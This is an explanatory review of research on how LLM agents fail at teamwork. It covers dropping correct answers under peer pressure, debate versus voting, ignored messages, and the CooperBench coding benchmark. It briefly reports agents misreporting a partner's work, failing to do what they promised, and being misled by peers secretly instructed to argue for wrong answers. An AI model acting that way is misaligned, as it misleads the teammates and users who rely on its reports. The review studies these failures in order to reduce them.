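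General warnings don't seem to help the sender much either. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026), agents rewrote 256 replies to users. By default, 52% of the replies failed. When agents were told that the user had seen only the conversation and none of the work behind it, 50% failed, a difference that could be due to chance. When they were given a list of what the reply must contain, including where the user could check the evidence, 43% failed. The list gave agents something specific to do, but the failure rate was still high, and users are not teammates.

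The same may hold for Alice. An instruction to compare the place, date and unit in every reply with those in her request would direct her attention to "upstairs", which the warning "Bob may be unreliable" doesn't do. Huang and colleagues didn't test such an instruction, so it is only a reasonable guess that it would work better than their warning.

### Using the corrected evidence

A model can notice a fault in a teammate's message and still repeat it. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) includes a question about the film *A League of Their Own*, which a model answered correctly when working alone. After seeing a teammate's answer about *Thelma & Louise*, the model correctly noted in its reasoning that the question was about *A League of Their Own*, but gave the teammate's answer anyway.

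The last step, redoing the reasoning, is easy to skip because the conclusion is already written down. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, provide some evidence of how much it matters. They wrote 32 kinds of puzzle that a model can usually solve when it has all the information, then split the information between two copies of the model and let them talk. The "collaboration tax" is the resulting drop in score:

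$$\text{tax} = s_{\text{alone, full information}} - s_{\text{pair, split information}}$$

The weakest of their 11 models lost roughly half of their solo score this way. In the failed conversations, Sun and colleagues found that pairs tended not to stick to facts that one of them had, ask each other for missing facts, combine both halves before answering, or recalculate the answer before accepting it. These four behaviours overlap with Alice's five steps, although here the agents' information is all correct and the faults arise in the conversation.

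Sun and colleagues then added to the prompt an instruction for each of the four, and also tried leaving out one instruction at a time.

| Instructions in the prompt | Share of the tax recovered |
|---|---|
| All four | 38% |
| All but "combine both halves" | 36% |
| All but "stick to known facts" | 28% |
| All but "ask for missing facts" | 18% |
| All but "recalculate before accepting" | 10% |

The margins of error are 13 to 15 percentage points, so the exact order is uncertain. Still, leaving out the instruction to recalculate removed most of the benefit, and leaving out the one to ask removed about half. In puzzles about finding paths on a map, where one wrong step makes the later steps wrong, the most important instruction was to recalculate, while in puzzles about satisfying a set of constraints it was to ask.

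Recalculating also protects against the overcorrection that Park and colleagues found, where a model drops a conclusion that other evidence still supports. If Bob's second reply is "none downstairs either, but there's a crate in the garage", Alice should recalculate whether the household needs apples instead of simply reversing her earlier decision.

### What to ask for

When Alice follows up, she can ask Bob how sure he is or what he saw. Chu and Shen (2026) show in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* that asking how sure he is can be useless even if his answer is accurate. In their example, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the customer received. If both types are equally likely, each agent can only say there is a 50% chance that the order and the delivery match. The agents can find out whether they match by telling each other the connector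 types, but not by exchanging their 50% estimates.

Chu and Shen measure what such reports lose with

$$\Delta_P = I(Y; U \mid S, P^*)$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $U$ the agents' private evidence, $S$ what they all know and $P^*$ the exact probability each agent would report. It is the amount the evidence would still reveal about the answer to someone who already had the probabilities. For readings from separate sensors with independent errors, $\Delta_P$ is zero, and probabilities are all the team needs. For the connectors it is one bit, which is the whole of a yes-or-no answer.

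In a test with more detailed orders, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the underlying facts gave it in all 60. It is therefore better for Alice to ask Bob where he looked and what was there than to ask how sure he is. His answer also lets her check whether he was in the right kitchen, which she couldn't do if he only said he was "80% sure".

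Asking before the teammate speaks can help too. In another of Chu and Shen's tests, one agent held a table of 16 or 64 entries and another needed a single entry. With messages limited to 64 tokens, 74 of 100 answers were correct when the first agent sent as much of the table as it could. All 100 were correct when the second agent first said which entry it needed. The advantage disappeared when software compressed the table enough to fit. One model, Gemma-4-E4B, often failed to benefit because in 32 of 50 exchanges its question didn't say which entry it needed.

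A complete message doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. When Qwen3.5-27B received a compressed table of 1,024 entries, it had all the information it needed but found the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases. It got all 25 right when its limit on reasoning was eight times higher, and also when it asked for the entry.

In *AgentAsk*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied which faults a single question can fix. They classified errors in 824 logs of agent teams, then trained a small model to read each message between agents and decide whether to ask about it, whom to ask and what to say.

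| Fault in the message | Share of errors in the logs | Cases where one question was enough |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong fact, figure or format | 36.8% | 75.4% |
| A missing detail | 29.1% | 82.5% |
| An unclear reference, such as two names for one thing | 27.3% | 58.3% |
| A job that doesn't suit the agent receiving it | 6.8% | 49.5% |

"Enough" means that the small model didn't ask again, which doesn't show that the answer became correct. The ranking is still plausible, because "How many apples?" has a short answer, while two agents who use "the kitchen" for different rooms can exchange several messages before either notices.

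Adding this small model to four existing systems raised their average accuracy by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points over five tests of maths, general knowledge and programming. With GPT-5 asking the questions instead, the gain was 4.4 to 4.7 points. On school maths problems in one of the systems, the small model added 8% to the running time and 4.9% to the cost, while GPT-5 added 29% to the time and 34% to the cost. The agents doing the work all ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old model that may have left more errors to fix than a current one would.

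The training rewarded a question if no further question was needed, and penalised asking too often. The penalty is important because a pointless question about a clear message also needs no follow-up, so it would earn the reward too. Without the penalty, running time rose by about 15% on one programming test, and accuracy fell by 2.2 points.

### Making faults easier to see

An agent can notice missing information more easily if the message has a field for each thing it should contain. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that passes an employee's travel request to a booking agent. If the request is ordinary prose, the booking agent may assume that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office. If the request is a form with the departure airport and cabin class left blank, the booking agent stops and asks.

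A form makes missing information easier to notice than wrong information. A field labelled "background check" would accept Marcus's April result. If the form also had a field for the month, ordinary software could compare April with March and reject the reply before the main agent read it. This only works for details the designer thought of in advance, as with the scope column in Alice's record.

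Software can also check what an agent is about to do with the information it has. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests this in a game for two agents sitting at opposite sides of a table. The agents have to put objects into four corner bins, but each can reach only two and knows only some of the rules, such as "the bear and the car go in the same row". On each turn, an agent can move an object, share a rule, ask about an object or pass.

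At each turn the model proposed four actions, and a program called a verifier chose the first that passed its checks. The verifier rejected impossible moves and pointless messages, such as repeating a rule the other agent had already received. It also combined the rules the agent knew. For example, if A and B had to share a row, and B and C did too, the verifier would reject a move that put A and C in different rows.

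With a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the game, the verifier raised the share of games solved from 58.7% to 89.3%. On games larger than those in the model's training, the share rose from 31% to 76%. Most of the gain came from combining the rules. A verifier that checked only for impossible moves reached 65.7%, and one that checked only the messages reached 65.0%. These two simpler verifiers would be fairly easy to build for other tasks, but the combined one needs new code for each kind of problem.

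Asking also worked better than volunteering in the game. With the verifier, agents that could ask and answer questions solved 82.7% of games, while agents that could only volunteer rules solved 65.3%. The agents that could only volunteer often repeated themselves, and 69% of the rules they shared were redundant even with the verifier's help. A pair in which one agent could only volunteer and the other could only ask and answer solved 41%.

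One version of Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.7% of games without exchanging messages or using a verifier, because the game refuses wrong placements and the agent could keep trying bins. This works when a mistake loses only one turn, but it wouldn't work for a decision like appointing a mine director. Thirty people who played with the agents also found the silent ones more confusing, although they solved about as many games with them (91.1%) as with agents that could both share and ask (92.2%).

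Training can make agents show more of their evidence in the first place. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, used a simple task in which a team has to pick the best of four options. Each option has five ratings of −1, 0 or 1, and the one with the highest total wins. Each agent sees only some of the ratings. Because the whole table is known to the software, it can calculate what every message is worth. It starts from the team's "surprisal":

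$$\Phi = -\sum_i \log_2 P(y^* \mid K_i)$$

Here $y^*$ is the best option and $P(y^* \mid K_i)$ is the probability that a perfect reasoner would assign to it, knowing only what agent $i$ knows. The reward for a message is the amount by which it lowers $\Phi$. If a message raises the probability of the best option from a quarter to a half for each of two teammates, the reward is two bits. A question earns the reward that a truthful answer would earn. A statement earns this reward only if it is true and the agent had grounds for it, so lucky guesses earn nothing. Agents also earn rewards for choosing sensibly and adding up the ratings correctly.

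An example from Chen and colleagues shows why it helps agents to show their evidence. Four agents had to count how often the word "delta" appeared among 16 words, and each agent held four of them. The true counts were 2, 1, 2 and 0, for a total of 5. Before training, the agents exchanged counts without showing their words. One count was wrong, and all four agents finished with a total of 18 without any of them objecting that there were only 16 words.

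After training, the third agent also made a mistake, reporting zero when it had two. In the next round it listed its words but still reported zero. The first agent read the list and corrected the count to two, and all four agents finished with 5. The third agent never noticed its mistake, but the first could because it had the words to count, whereas "zero" alone would have given it no reason to ask.

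Chen and colleagues trained three small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and tested them on seven other team tasks. Each model improved at least slightly on every task, and average scores rose by 3.5 to 4.6 percentage points, compared with 0.2 to 1.6 points when training rewarded only the team's final result. With Qwen3 8B, the share of agents that listed all their data in the type of task above rose from 55.3% to 65.4%.

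The trained agents improved at some of the five steps. In an analysis of conversations from three of the tasks, the share in which agents went ahead without a clarification they needed fell from 36.4% to 32.0%, and the share with missing or incomplete checks fell from 51.3% to 45.9%. Checks that reached the wrong conclusion remained about as common, at 20.8% after training and 20.1% before. Training took about 15 hours per model, and scores on general tests of maths, knowledge and following instructions changed by less than one point.

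The method needs a task in which software knows all the facts, so designers can't apply the same rewards directly to open-ended work. It also has a weakness that matters for Alice, because the software accepts teammates' reports when it scores an agent's choices and sums, unless the agent's own information contradicts them. If two reports conflict, the software uses the most recent one. An agent can therefore earn full marks for correctly adding up a false rating. The software penalizes only the agent that invented the rating.

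## Giving up a correct belief because teammates disagree

Alice has just seen an apple on the kitchen counter. Five teammates write that there is no apple in the kitchen, and none of them says how they know. As with Bob and Charlie earlier, how much she should change her mind depends on how many of them looked for themselves. An agent that gives way without considering this will sometimes give up a correct belief only because it is outnumbered.

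### Two rates, not two counts

Researchers usually test this with quiz questions. The agent answers a question alone, reads its peers' answers (often invented by the researchers), and answers again. A change from right to wrong is a harmful revision, and the reverse is a beneficial one.

Raw counts of the two kinds of change are misleading, because an agent that is usually right has many right answers to lose and few wrong ones to fix. Here are two invented agents that each answer 100 questions.

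| | Strong agent | Weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 80 | 40 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 8 | 8 |
| **Harmful revision rate** | 10% | 20% |
| Wrong at first | 20 | 60 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 6 | 6 |
| **Beneficial revision rate** | 30% | 10% |

The counts are identical, but the strong agent accepts corrections three times as readily as it gives up right answers, and the weak agent gives up right answers twice as readily as it accepts corrections. The rates therefore have to be worked out within each starting group:

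$$h = P(\text{wrong at the end} \mid \text{right at first}), \qquad b = P(\text{right at the end} \mid \text{wrong at first})$$

If the agent is right at first with probability $p$, reading its peers' answers changes its accuracy by

$$(1-p)\,b - p\,h$$

For both agents in the table, this is a loss of two percentage points. An agent that is right 80% of the time gains from listening only if $b$ is more than four times $h$, so an agent that is already usually right can lose by listening even if it is fairly discerning.

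### What a unanimous group can do

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, measured both rates in one experiment. They gave four open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) 2,500 multiple-choice questions from seven datasets, including logic puzzles, science and common misconceptions. Each model answered a question, read one-line messages from six invented peers, such as "I go with (B)", and then answered again with its first answer still visible.

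The peers either all gave the right answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or were mixed. In a mixed group, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

| Model | Harmful rate, mixed peers | Harmful rate, all wrong | Beneficial rate, mixed peers | Beneficial rate, all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
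| Mistral 7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

Compared with mixed peers, a unanimously wrong group raised harmful revision by 47.3 percentage points, while a unanimously right group raised beneficial revision by only 18.8. Qu and colleagues suggest that because the peers gave no reasons, their answers may have made a model doubt a right answer without helping it solve a question it got wrong. They add that the questions a model got wrong were probably harder.

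The choice of baseline also exaggerates the difference. The right answer already had the most votes in the mixed group, so making everyone right only added to its lead, while making everyone wrong removed all three right votes and gave one wrong option six. The rates under unanimous groups, 62.9% and 51.5%, are closer together than the increases. Qwen shows hardly any asymmetry because it followed nearly every unanimous group, right or wrong, while Gemma rarely followed anyone.

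Titles had a smaller effect. Calling one of the mixed peers something like "team leader" raised harmful revision from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered beneficial revision from 32.7% to 30.4%. In another test, all the peers with titles backed one answer and all those without backed another. As the number of peers with titles rose from one to five, the models switched to the titled peers' answer more often, by about 30 percentage points when it was right and 28 when it was wrong. But the titled peers also went from a minority to a majority, so this test can't separate the effect of titles from the effect of numbers.

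When a model was already wrong and all its peers agreed on a different wrong option, it also switched to their answer 56.8% of the time. These switches increase agreement among the final answers, which someone who sees only those answers might mistake for evidence that they are correct.

### Would the agent have changed its answer anyway?

The models in Qu and colleagues' study changed 25.3% of their answers even when all six peers said they were unsure. These peers gave no answer to conform to, so some revisions must have a cause other than conformity. In an experiment without a control, researchers would count such revisions as conformity whenever the new answer happened to match a peer's.

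Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separate the causes by putting the same agent through three conditions, each starting from the same first answer:

- **Reconsidering alone.** The agent sees no peers, so any change is spontaneous instability.
- **Answers only.** The agent sees what its peers answered. If it kept its answer when alone and now adopts a peer's, this counts as conformity to a stance.
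- **Answers and reasons.** The agent also sees its peers' reasoning. If it kept its answer in both other conditions and now adopts a peer's, this counts as persuasion by reasons.

Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro. The main analysis covers 1,040 questions on which they disagreed, or 5,200 agent-question pairs.

| What the agent did | Pairs | Share | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
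|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed when reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 37.0% | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Conformed to a stance | 960 | 18.5% | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Was persuaded by reasons | 487 | 9.4% | 166 | 146 | 175 |
| Changed in some other way | 143 | 2.8% | – | – | – |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% | – | – | – |

Instability was more common than conformity. Agents that saw only their peers' answers changed their own in 2,436 cases, of which 39.4% met the definition of conformity. In 55.1%, the agent had also changed its answer when reconsidering alone, though not always to the same answer.

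The conformity row is easier to interpret with the method from the first table. Among agents that held steady when alone, 20.1% of the 1,466 that started out right gave up their answer, and 19.3% of the 1,811 that started out wrong adopted the right one. These rates are nearly equal, but the second understates how often agents accepted a correction when one was available, because 891 of the agents that started out wrong had no peer with the right answer to copy. When Hao and colleagues compared only cases where correction was possible and adjusted for how many peers shared the agent's first answer, agents adopted a right answer 33.1% of the time and gave one up 24.4% of the time.

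The two studies mostly differ in what the peers said, so this does not necessarily contradict the claim that models are easier to mislead than to correct. In Qu and colleagues' mixed groups, where the right answer was also available, beneficial revision was twice as common as harmful revision. Harmful revision was more common only when every peer backed the same wrong answer. Hao and colleagues also varied the number of right peers directly, and GPT-4o's final accuracy depended largely on that number. It was 5.6% when none of the four peers were right, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

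The three categories describe patterns of answers and don't establish what caused any particular change. An agent that kept its answer once when alone might have changed it on another try, so some of the "conformity" is probably instability too. The wording of the request also matters. On a different set of questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when explicitly asked to reconsider. The shares won't carry over to other models either, since the rate of spontaneous change on MMLU-Pro was 11.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74.1% for Qwen3-Plus.

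When agents changed their answers because of a peer's reasons rather than to conform, slightly more changes went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Hao and colleagues tested what kind of text persuades by having a single peer defend a wrong answer in different ways. They used 500 cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead in them, so the overall rates are high by design. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64.4% of the time when the peer gave only the answer, 78.2% when the peer added general text that solved nothing, and 87.0% when the peer gave a plausible but false argument about the question. DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted it less often with the general text (11.8%) than with the answer alone (20.0%), but more often with the false argument (37.2%). A peer's reasons therefore help an agent only if it can tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones.

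### Weaker, stronger and wordier teammates

In those experiments, the peers were invented or were copies of the same model. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) instead mixed models of different ability. They formed teams of three from various combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the much weaker Mistral 7B. The models answered questions, read each other's reasoning for two rounds and then voted. The researchers compared this final vote with a vote on the models' first answers.

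A team of two Llamas and one Mistral scored 8.0 points lower on common-sense questions after debating, 8.2 lower on general knowledge and 6.8 lower on school maths. A team of three Llamas had no weaker member and still lost 4.4, 3.8 and 3.4 points, so Mistral's presence accounts for at most about half of the first team's losses. Debate lowered the scores of all ten teams on the common-sense questions. Results on the other two tests were mixed, and a team with one of each model gained 5.6 points on general knowledge and 3.4 on maths. Most of the smaller differences could be due to chance, as each figure comes from five samples of 100 questions.

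Wynn and colleagues also report that agents changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. As the first table shows, such counts depend on how many answers were right to begin with. GPT-4o-mini got 93.2% of the maths questions right on its own, so it started with almost 14 right answers for every wrong one. The falls in team accuracy are better evidence of harm. Agents were most likely to give up a right answer when nobody else on the team shared it.

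Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that consults five peers and then decides for a user (*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*). They secretly instructed some peers to argue for a particular wrong answer. This table shows the deciding agent's accuracy on ten-option social science questions when all six agents ran on the same model.

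| Peers arguing for the wrong answer | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No peers consulted | 72.8% | 66.5% | 61.0% |
| 0 of 5 | 75.0% | 66.5% | 61.5% |
| 1 of 5 | 75.0% | 66.5% | 61.5% |
| 2 of 5 | 73.5% | 65.5% | 57.0% |
| 3 of 5 | 66.0% | 51.0% | 36.0% |
| 4 of 5 | 54.5% | 35.5% | 17.5% |
| 5 of 5 | 41.5% | 16.5% | 0.5% |

One or two dishonest peers did little harm, but accuracy dropped sharply once they were the majority. Accuracy fell even for o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length. On questions about race where the text didn't give enough information and the right answer was "unknown", it fell from 99.0% with honest peers to 27.8% with five dishonest ones. When the text contained the answer, it fell less, from 99.5% to 71.7%.

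The deciding agent never gave a first answer of its own, so these figures don't measure how often agents revise their answers. It was also instructed not to explain itself and to choose "based on the responses generated by other agents", so when it sided with the majority, it was partly following instructions.

Ko and colleagues made the bad peers seem more expert by running them on a more capable model, without giving them any title. A Qwen2.5 7B agent with three bad peers scored 29.9% on MMLU-Pro when the peers also ran on the 7B model and 22.6% when they ran on the 14B version. A more capable peer usually deserves more trust, so this weakness comes from a habit that is normally useful.

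A message's length is a poor guide to whether it is true. When a single bad peer stretched its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs, Qwen2.5 7B's score on questions about social bias fell by 3 to 4 points. The 14B model's score fell by about 10 points on those questions whose answer was stated in the text, and barely changed on the others. Alice should check what a long message adds to "there is no apple" before she gives it extra weight.

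Agents sometimes give up a right answer without conforming to their teammates. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran teams of ten identical small models for three rounds on hard maths problems. Ministral 3 8B gave up right answers 70.0% of the time after reading its peers' reasoning, but adopted the most common answer only 26.5% of the time. Agreement within the team was lower than when the agents worked separately. The long prompt seems to have confused the model. The team's vote was right on 20.7% of problems, although at least one agent had the right answer on 53.0%. Agents that only rechecked their own work were right on 48.3%.

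### Why debate may add nothing to a vote

Agents in a debate can correct each other, but they can also mislead each other. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that, under certain assumptions, debate does not change, on average, how likely an agent is to be right.

In their model, an agent's belief is a set of weights $\alpha^{(1)}, \dots, \alpha^{(K)}$, one for each possible answer. Answer 1 is the right one. The agent gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the total weight, so its chance of being right is

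$$p_t = \frac{\alpha_t^{(1)}}{\sum_k \alpha_t^{(k)}}$$

After each round, the agent adds one unit of weight to each answer for every agent that gave it, including itself.

Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of the five will give the right answer. The average new belief is then $(6+3)/(10+5)$, which is 60% again. In general, if the total weight is $A$ and the agent hears $N$ answers that are each right with probability $p$, then

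$$\mathbb{E}[p_{t+1}] = \frac{pA + pN}{A + N} = p$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. A single debate can still raise or lower the agents' belief in the right answer. Three right answers out of five leave it unchanged, four raise it to 67%, and two lower it to 53%. Over many debates, the gains and losses cancel out.

Voting does help in this example. A majority of five such agents is right 68.3% of the time, because independent errors partly cancel. If the agents debate for one round first, that falls slightly to 67.5%, because they have all heard the same answers and their errors have become more alike. Voting helps only if the right answer is the most likely one to begin with. If each agent were right only 40% of the time, a vote would be right even less often.

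The proof needs three assumptions:

1. Agents react only to how many peers gave each answer. Reasons and evidence have no effect.
2. A right answer carries no more weight than a wrong one.
3. The peers an agent hears have, on average, the same chance of being right as the agent itself. This holds, for example, when identical agents all hear each other.

Real exchanges often break these assumptions. If Bob writes that he is standing at the counter and can see behind the cereal box, he gives Alice an observation she lacked, which a count of opinions would leave out. A proof that is easy to check, or a program that passes its tests, should also persuade more agents than a wrong answer does. In the example, the average belief would rise from 60% to about 66% after one round if right answers counted double, but fall to about 54% if wrong answers did, perhaps because they came with longer arguments.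 Teams whose members differ in ability break the third assumption, so a weak agent can do better after hearing strong ones, while the strong ones do worse after hearing it.

Choi and colleagues' experiments mostly agree with the theorem. Averaged over seven tests, five copies of Qwen2.5 7B scored 76.9% with a vote on their first answers and no more than 73.8% under any of nine forms of debate. For Llama 3.1 8B the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%. Debate did better on some tests, such as common-sense questions, where Qwen scored 83.0% with a vote and up to 85.7% with debate. The theorem also predicts that individual accuracy stays level from round to round. It usually did, but on formal logic Qwen's fell from 49.4% after the first round to 40.5% after the fifth, so the agents did worse there than a vote on their first answers.

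Hao and colleagues found a similar result with GPT-4o and a better control. On questions where the agents disagreed, individual accuracy was 45.9% after agents read their peers' answers and reasons, compared with 42.2% after they reconsidered alone. But over all 4,900 questions, the vote was right 77.35% of the time in both conditions. Exchanging reasons corrected the vote on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107, and it used 57% more tokens.

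In all of these tests, each agent could see the full question. When each agent holds a different part of the evidence, as with the two connectors in the earlier example, voting can't replace communication because no agent knows enough to cast a useful vote.

### Teaching an agent when to hold out

In tests, telling agents like Alice to think for themselves tends to reduce both harmful revision, where they give up a correct answer, and beneficial revision, where they correct a wrong one. When Qu and colleagues asked models to reason step by step, harmful revision under unanimously wrong peers fell from 63.9% to 36.5%, but the models also became less willing to accept corrections. Asking them to reflect once more before settling on an answer cut harmful revision to 41.2% and beneficial revision under unanimously right peers from 52.7% to 33.4%. After reflecting, the models mostly went back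 to their first answer, whether or not it was right.

Wynn and colleagues told agents that only correct answers would earn a payoff. The agents gave up correct answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often.

Hao and colleagues tested a prompt that encouraged independence. It raised accuracy by 14.6 points when they used the answer key to pick out agents that were right and at high risk of being misled. In practice, an agent doesn't know whether it is right. When they picked agents without the key, by how likely they were to follow a peer, the prompt reduced harmful adoption by 1.4 points and beneficial adoption by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

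Training can go wrong in the same way. Suppose every training example shows an agent with a right answer facing a teammate with a wrong one, and rewards the agent for keeping its answer. An agent that checks each argument and rejects the bad ones gets the full reward, but so does one that never changes its mind. Never changing its mind is simpler to learn, and no example penalises it, so training produces a stubborn agent with $h = 0$ and $b = 0$, which performs exactly as well as it would alone. Training only on good corrections instead produces an agent that believes any teammate.

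In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal trained models to prefer holding out in some conversations and giving way in others. They built the training examples by having models discuss questions in pairs and branching each conversation into a tree of possible continuations. Models trained only to resist persuasion did poorly at accepting it, and vice versa. Training on both gave the best results when the two kinds of persuasion were mixed. Before this training, the result of a debate between a strong and a weak model depended on which one answered first, but afterwards the strong model more consistently improved the weak one's performance.

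Developers must choose what share of training conversations call for the agent to keep its belief. If that share is 90%, an agent that never changes its mind still scores 90%. An agent trained to work with careful teammates may also trust careless ones too much.

Later work has given agents more to rely on than their teammates' current arguments. Epistemic Context Learning, described earlier, adds the peers' track records. Wynn and colleagues cite work from 2025 that trained agents for separate roles, one proposing answers and another criticising them, and outperformed earlier debates between untrained agents.

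Results from Choi and colleagues give an idea of how much debate could improve if agents never gave up correct answers. In one version of their five-round debate, software with access to the answer key froze each agent's answer as soon as it was right, but let agents keep revising wrong answers. Qwen's average rose from about 71% to 82.9%, compared with 76.9% for a plain vote on the agents' first answers. They also tried freezing answers that matched the majority, which doesn't require the key. That reached 75.2%, better than the original debate but still slightly worse than the vote.

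## Hearing a teammate and acting as if nothing was said

Bob writes to Alice that he has already put the apple in the fridge. She replies "Thanks!" and walks to the counter to fetch the apple. An agent that gives way too easily at least takes its teammates' messages into account, but Alice answers Bob's message without changing her plan. The best evidence on this failure comes from agents that write software together, because their messages and the resulting code are both on record.

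### Two programmers in separate rooms

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 652 tasks built from 12 open-source code libraries. Each task consists of two features to add to the same program. Two agents get one feature each and work in separate copies of the code. Neither can see the other's copy or assignment, but they can write to each other at any time, and a message appears in the partner's next prompt. When both have finished, software merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes all of them.

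The researchers wrote a joint solution that passes every test, so the two features are compatible. But the features usually involve the same part of the code, and in 77.3% of tasks their reference solutions conflict when merged. The agents therefore have to agree on who changes what.

The table shows the share of tasks solved by one agent that did both features, and by pairs with and without messages.

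| Model | One agent | Pair with messages | Pair without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.9% | 27.3% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 21.6% | 13.3% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 6.3% | 4.6% | 3.4% |

Khatua and colleagues round the success rate of the two leading pairs to 25%, about half of what one agent achieved. They call this drop the curse of coordination. On a small set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent adds a feature that also has to pass, success would fall even without added coordination problems, but only to about 57% with three agents and 47% with four.

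Splitting the work doesn't have to cause this many failures. In the version presented at a conference in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten. The best models failed about half the time as a pair, even on tasks where each agent could do its own feature alone.

### What the messages changed

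The agents spent up to 20% of their steps writing to each other. The messages reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models but had no significant effect on success for any of them.

The way the software merges code helps to explain this. With an ordinary merge, GPT-5 pairs solved 20.4% of tasks when they could message each other and 13.9% when they couldn't. If the ordinary merge didn't produce a working program, the software tried keeping both agents' versions of the conflicting lines, and then tried using a small model trained to resolve trivial conflicts. After these repairs, pairs solved 27.9% of tasks whether or not they could message each other. So the messages mostly prevented conflicts that the software could have fixed anyway.

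They did much less to make the two halves of the program work together. In one task, two agents worked on a function that groups a list of items, such as users by city. One had to add an option to treat "CA" and "ca" as different cities, and the other an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages, totaling more than 3,000 words, almost entirely about which lines each would edit. The first agent correctly wrote that its option should be off by default. The second added both options to its own copy to avoid a conflict, then reported that the first agent's option was on by default. Neither agent noticed the contradiction. One follow-up question would probably have resolved it.

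### The plan that stays the same

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand and assigned each a main cause.

- In 42%, one agent had clearly said what it was doing, and the other went ahead as if that work weren't happening.
- In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised.
- In 26%, the agents failed to exchange information they needed, for instance because one never answered a direct question.

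In an example of the most common cause, Agent A said it would edit `prompts.py` and call a function that Agent B was writing. B replied that it would insert an object called `GLOBAL_FILTERS` and said where. A had all the information it needed, but it wrote its changes as if B's insertion would not be there, and the merge failed.

An agent can also acknowledge a warning and still carry on. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an agent telling its partner that adding a section to its branch "WILL create a merge conflict". The partner answered that it would add the complete section, including the warning agent's part. It did so but got that part wrong. The merged program contained the wrong version and failed the tests.

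With only 50 runs, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 56%. Assigning a cause also takes judgment. Khatua and colleagues report that human labels matched an automatic classifier in 48 of 50 cases, but those labels described visible symptoms, such as duplicated work, not their causes.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) report a far lower figure in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, which presents MAST, a list of 14 ways in which multi-agent systems fail. Ignoring another agent's input made up about 2% of the failures they recorded. The two studies count different things. Many of the systems behind MAST pass work along a fixed sequence of roles, so each agent starts with its predecessor's output. MAST also has another, much more common category for agents whose actions don't match their own reasoning, which could include some cases like Alice's. The CooperBench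 figure is a share of failed runs in which two agents worked simultaneously on overlapping code. Ignored messages are therefore probably a serious problem for that kind of teamwork and a smaller one elsewhere.

### Newer models

CooperBench (2026), the project behind the benchmark, repeated the comparison in May with GPT-5.5. It also let some pairs share their code through Git, the standard tool for exchanging and merging changes. A third arrangement was a team with a shared task list, a shared folder and a lead agent that combined both features itself. CooperBench ran all of these on 50 tasks and also tried a different agent program on the same model.

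| Test with GPT-5.5 | One agent | Pair, messages only | Pair, messages and Git | Team with a lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark, Codex | 56% | – | 51% | 61% |
| 50 tasks, Codex | 48% | 26% | 56% | 62% |
| 50 tasks, mini-SWE-agent | 56% | – | 42% | 58% |

Again, pairs that could only message each other did about half as well as one agent. With Codex, Git brought pairs up to roughly the level of one agent, but with mini-SWE-agent it did not. CooperBench puts the noise in the 50-task rows at about 7 points, and in another Codex run on 50 tasks the order reversed, with 54% for one agent and 50% for pairs with Git.

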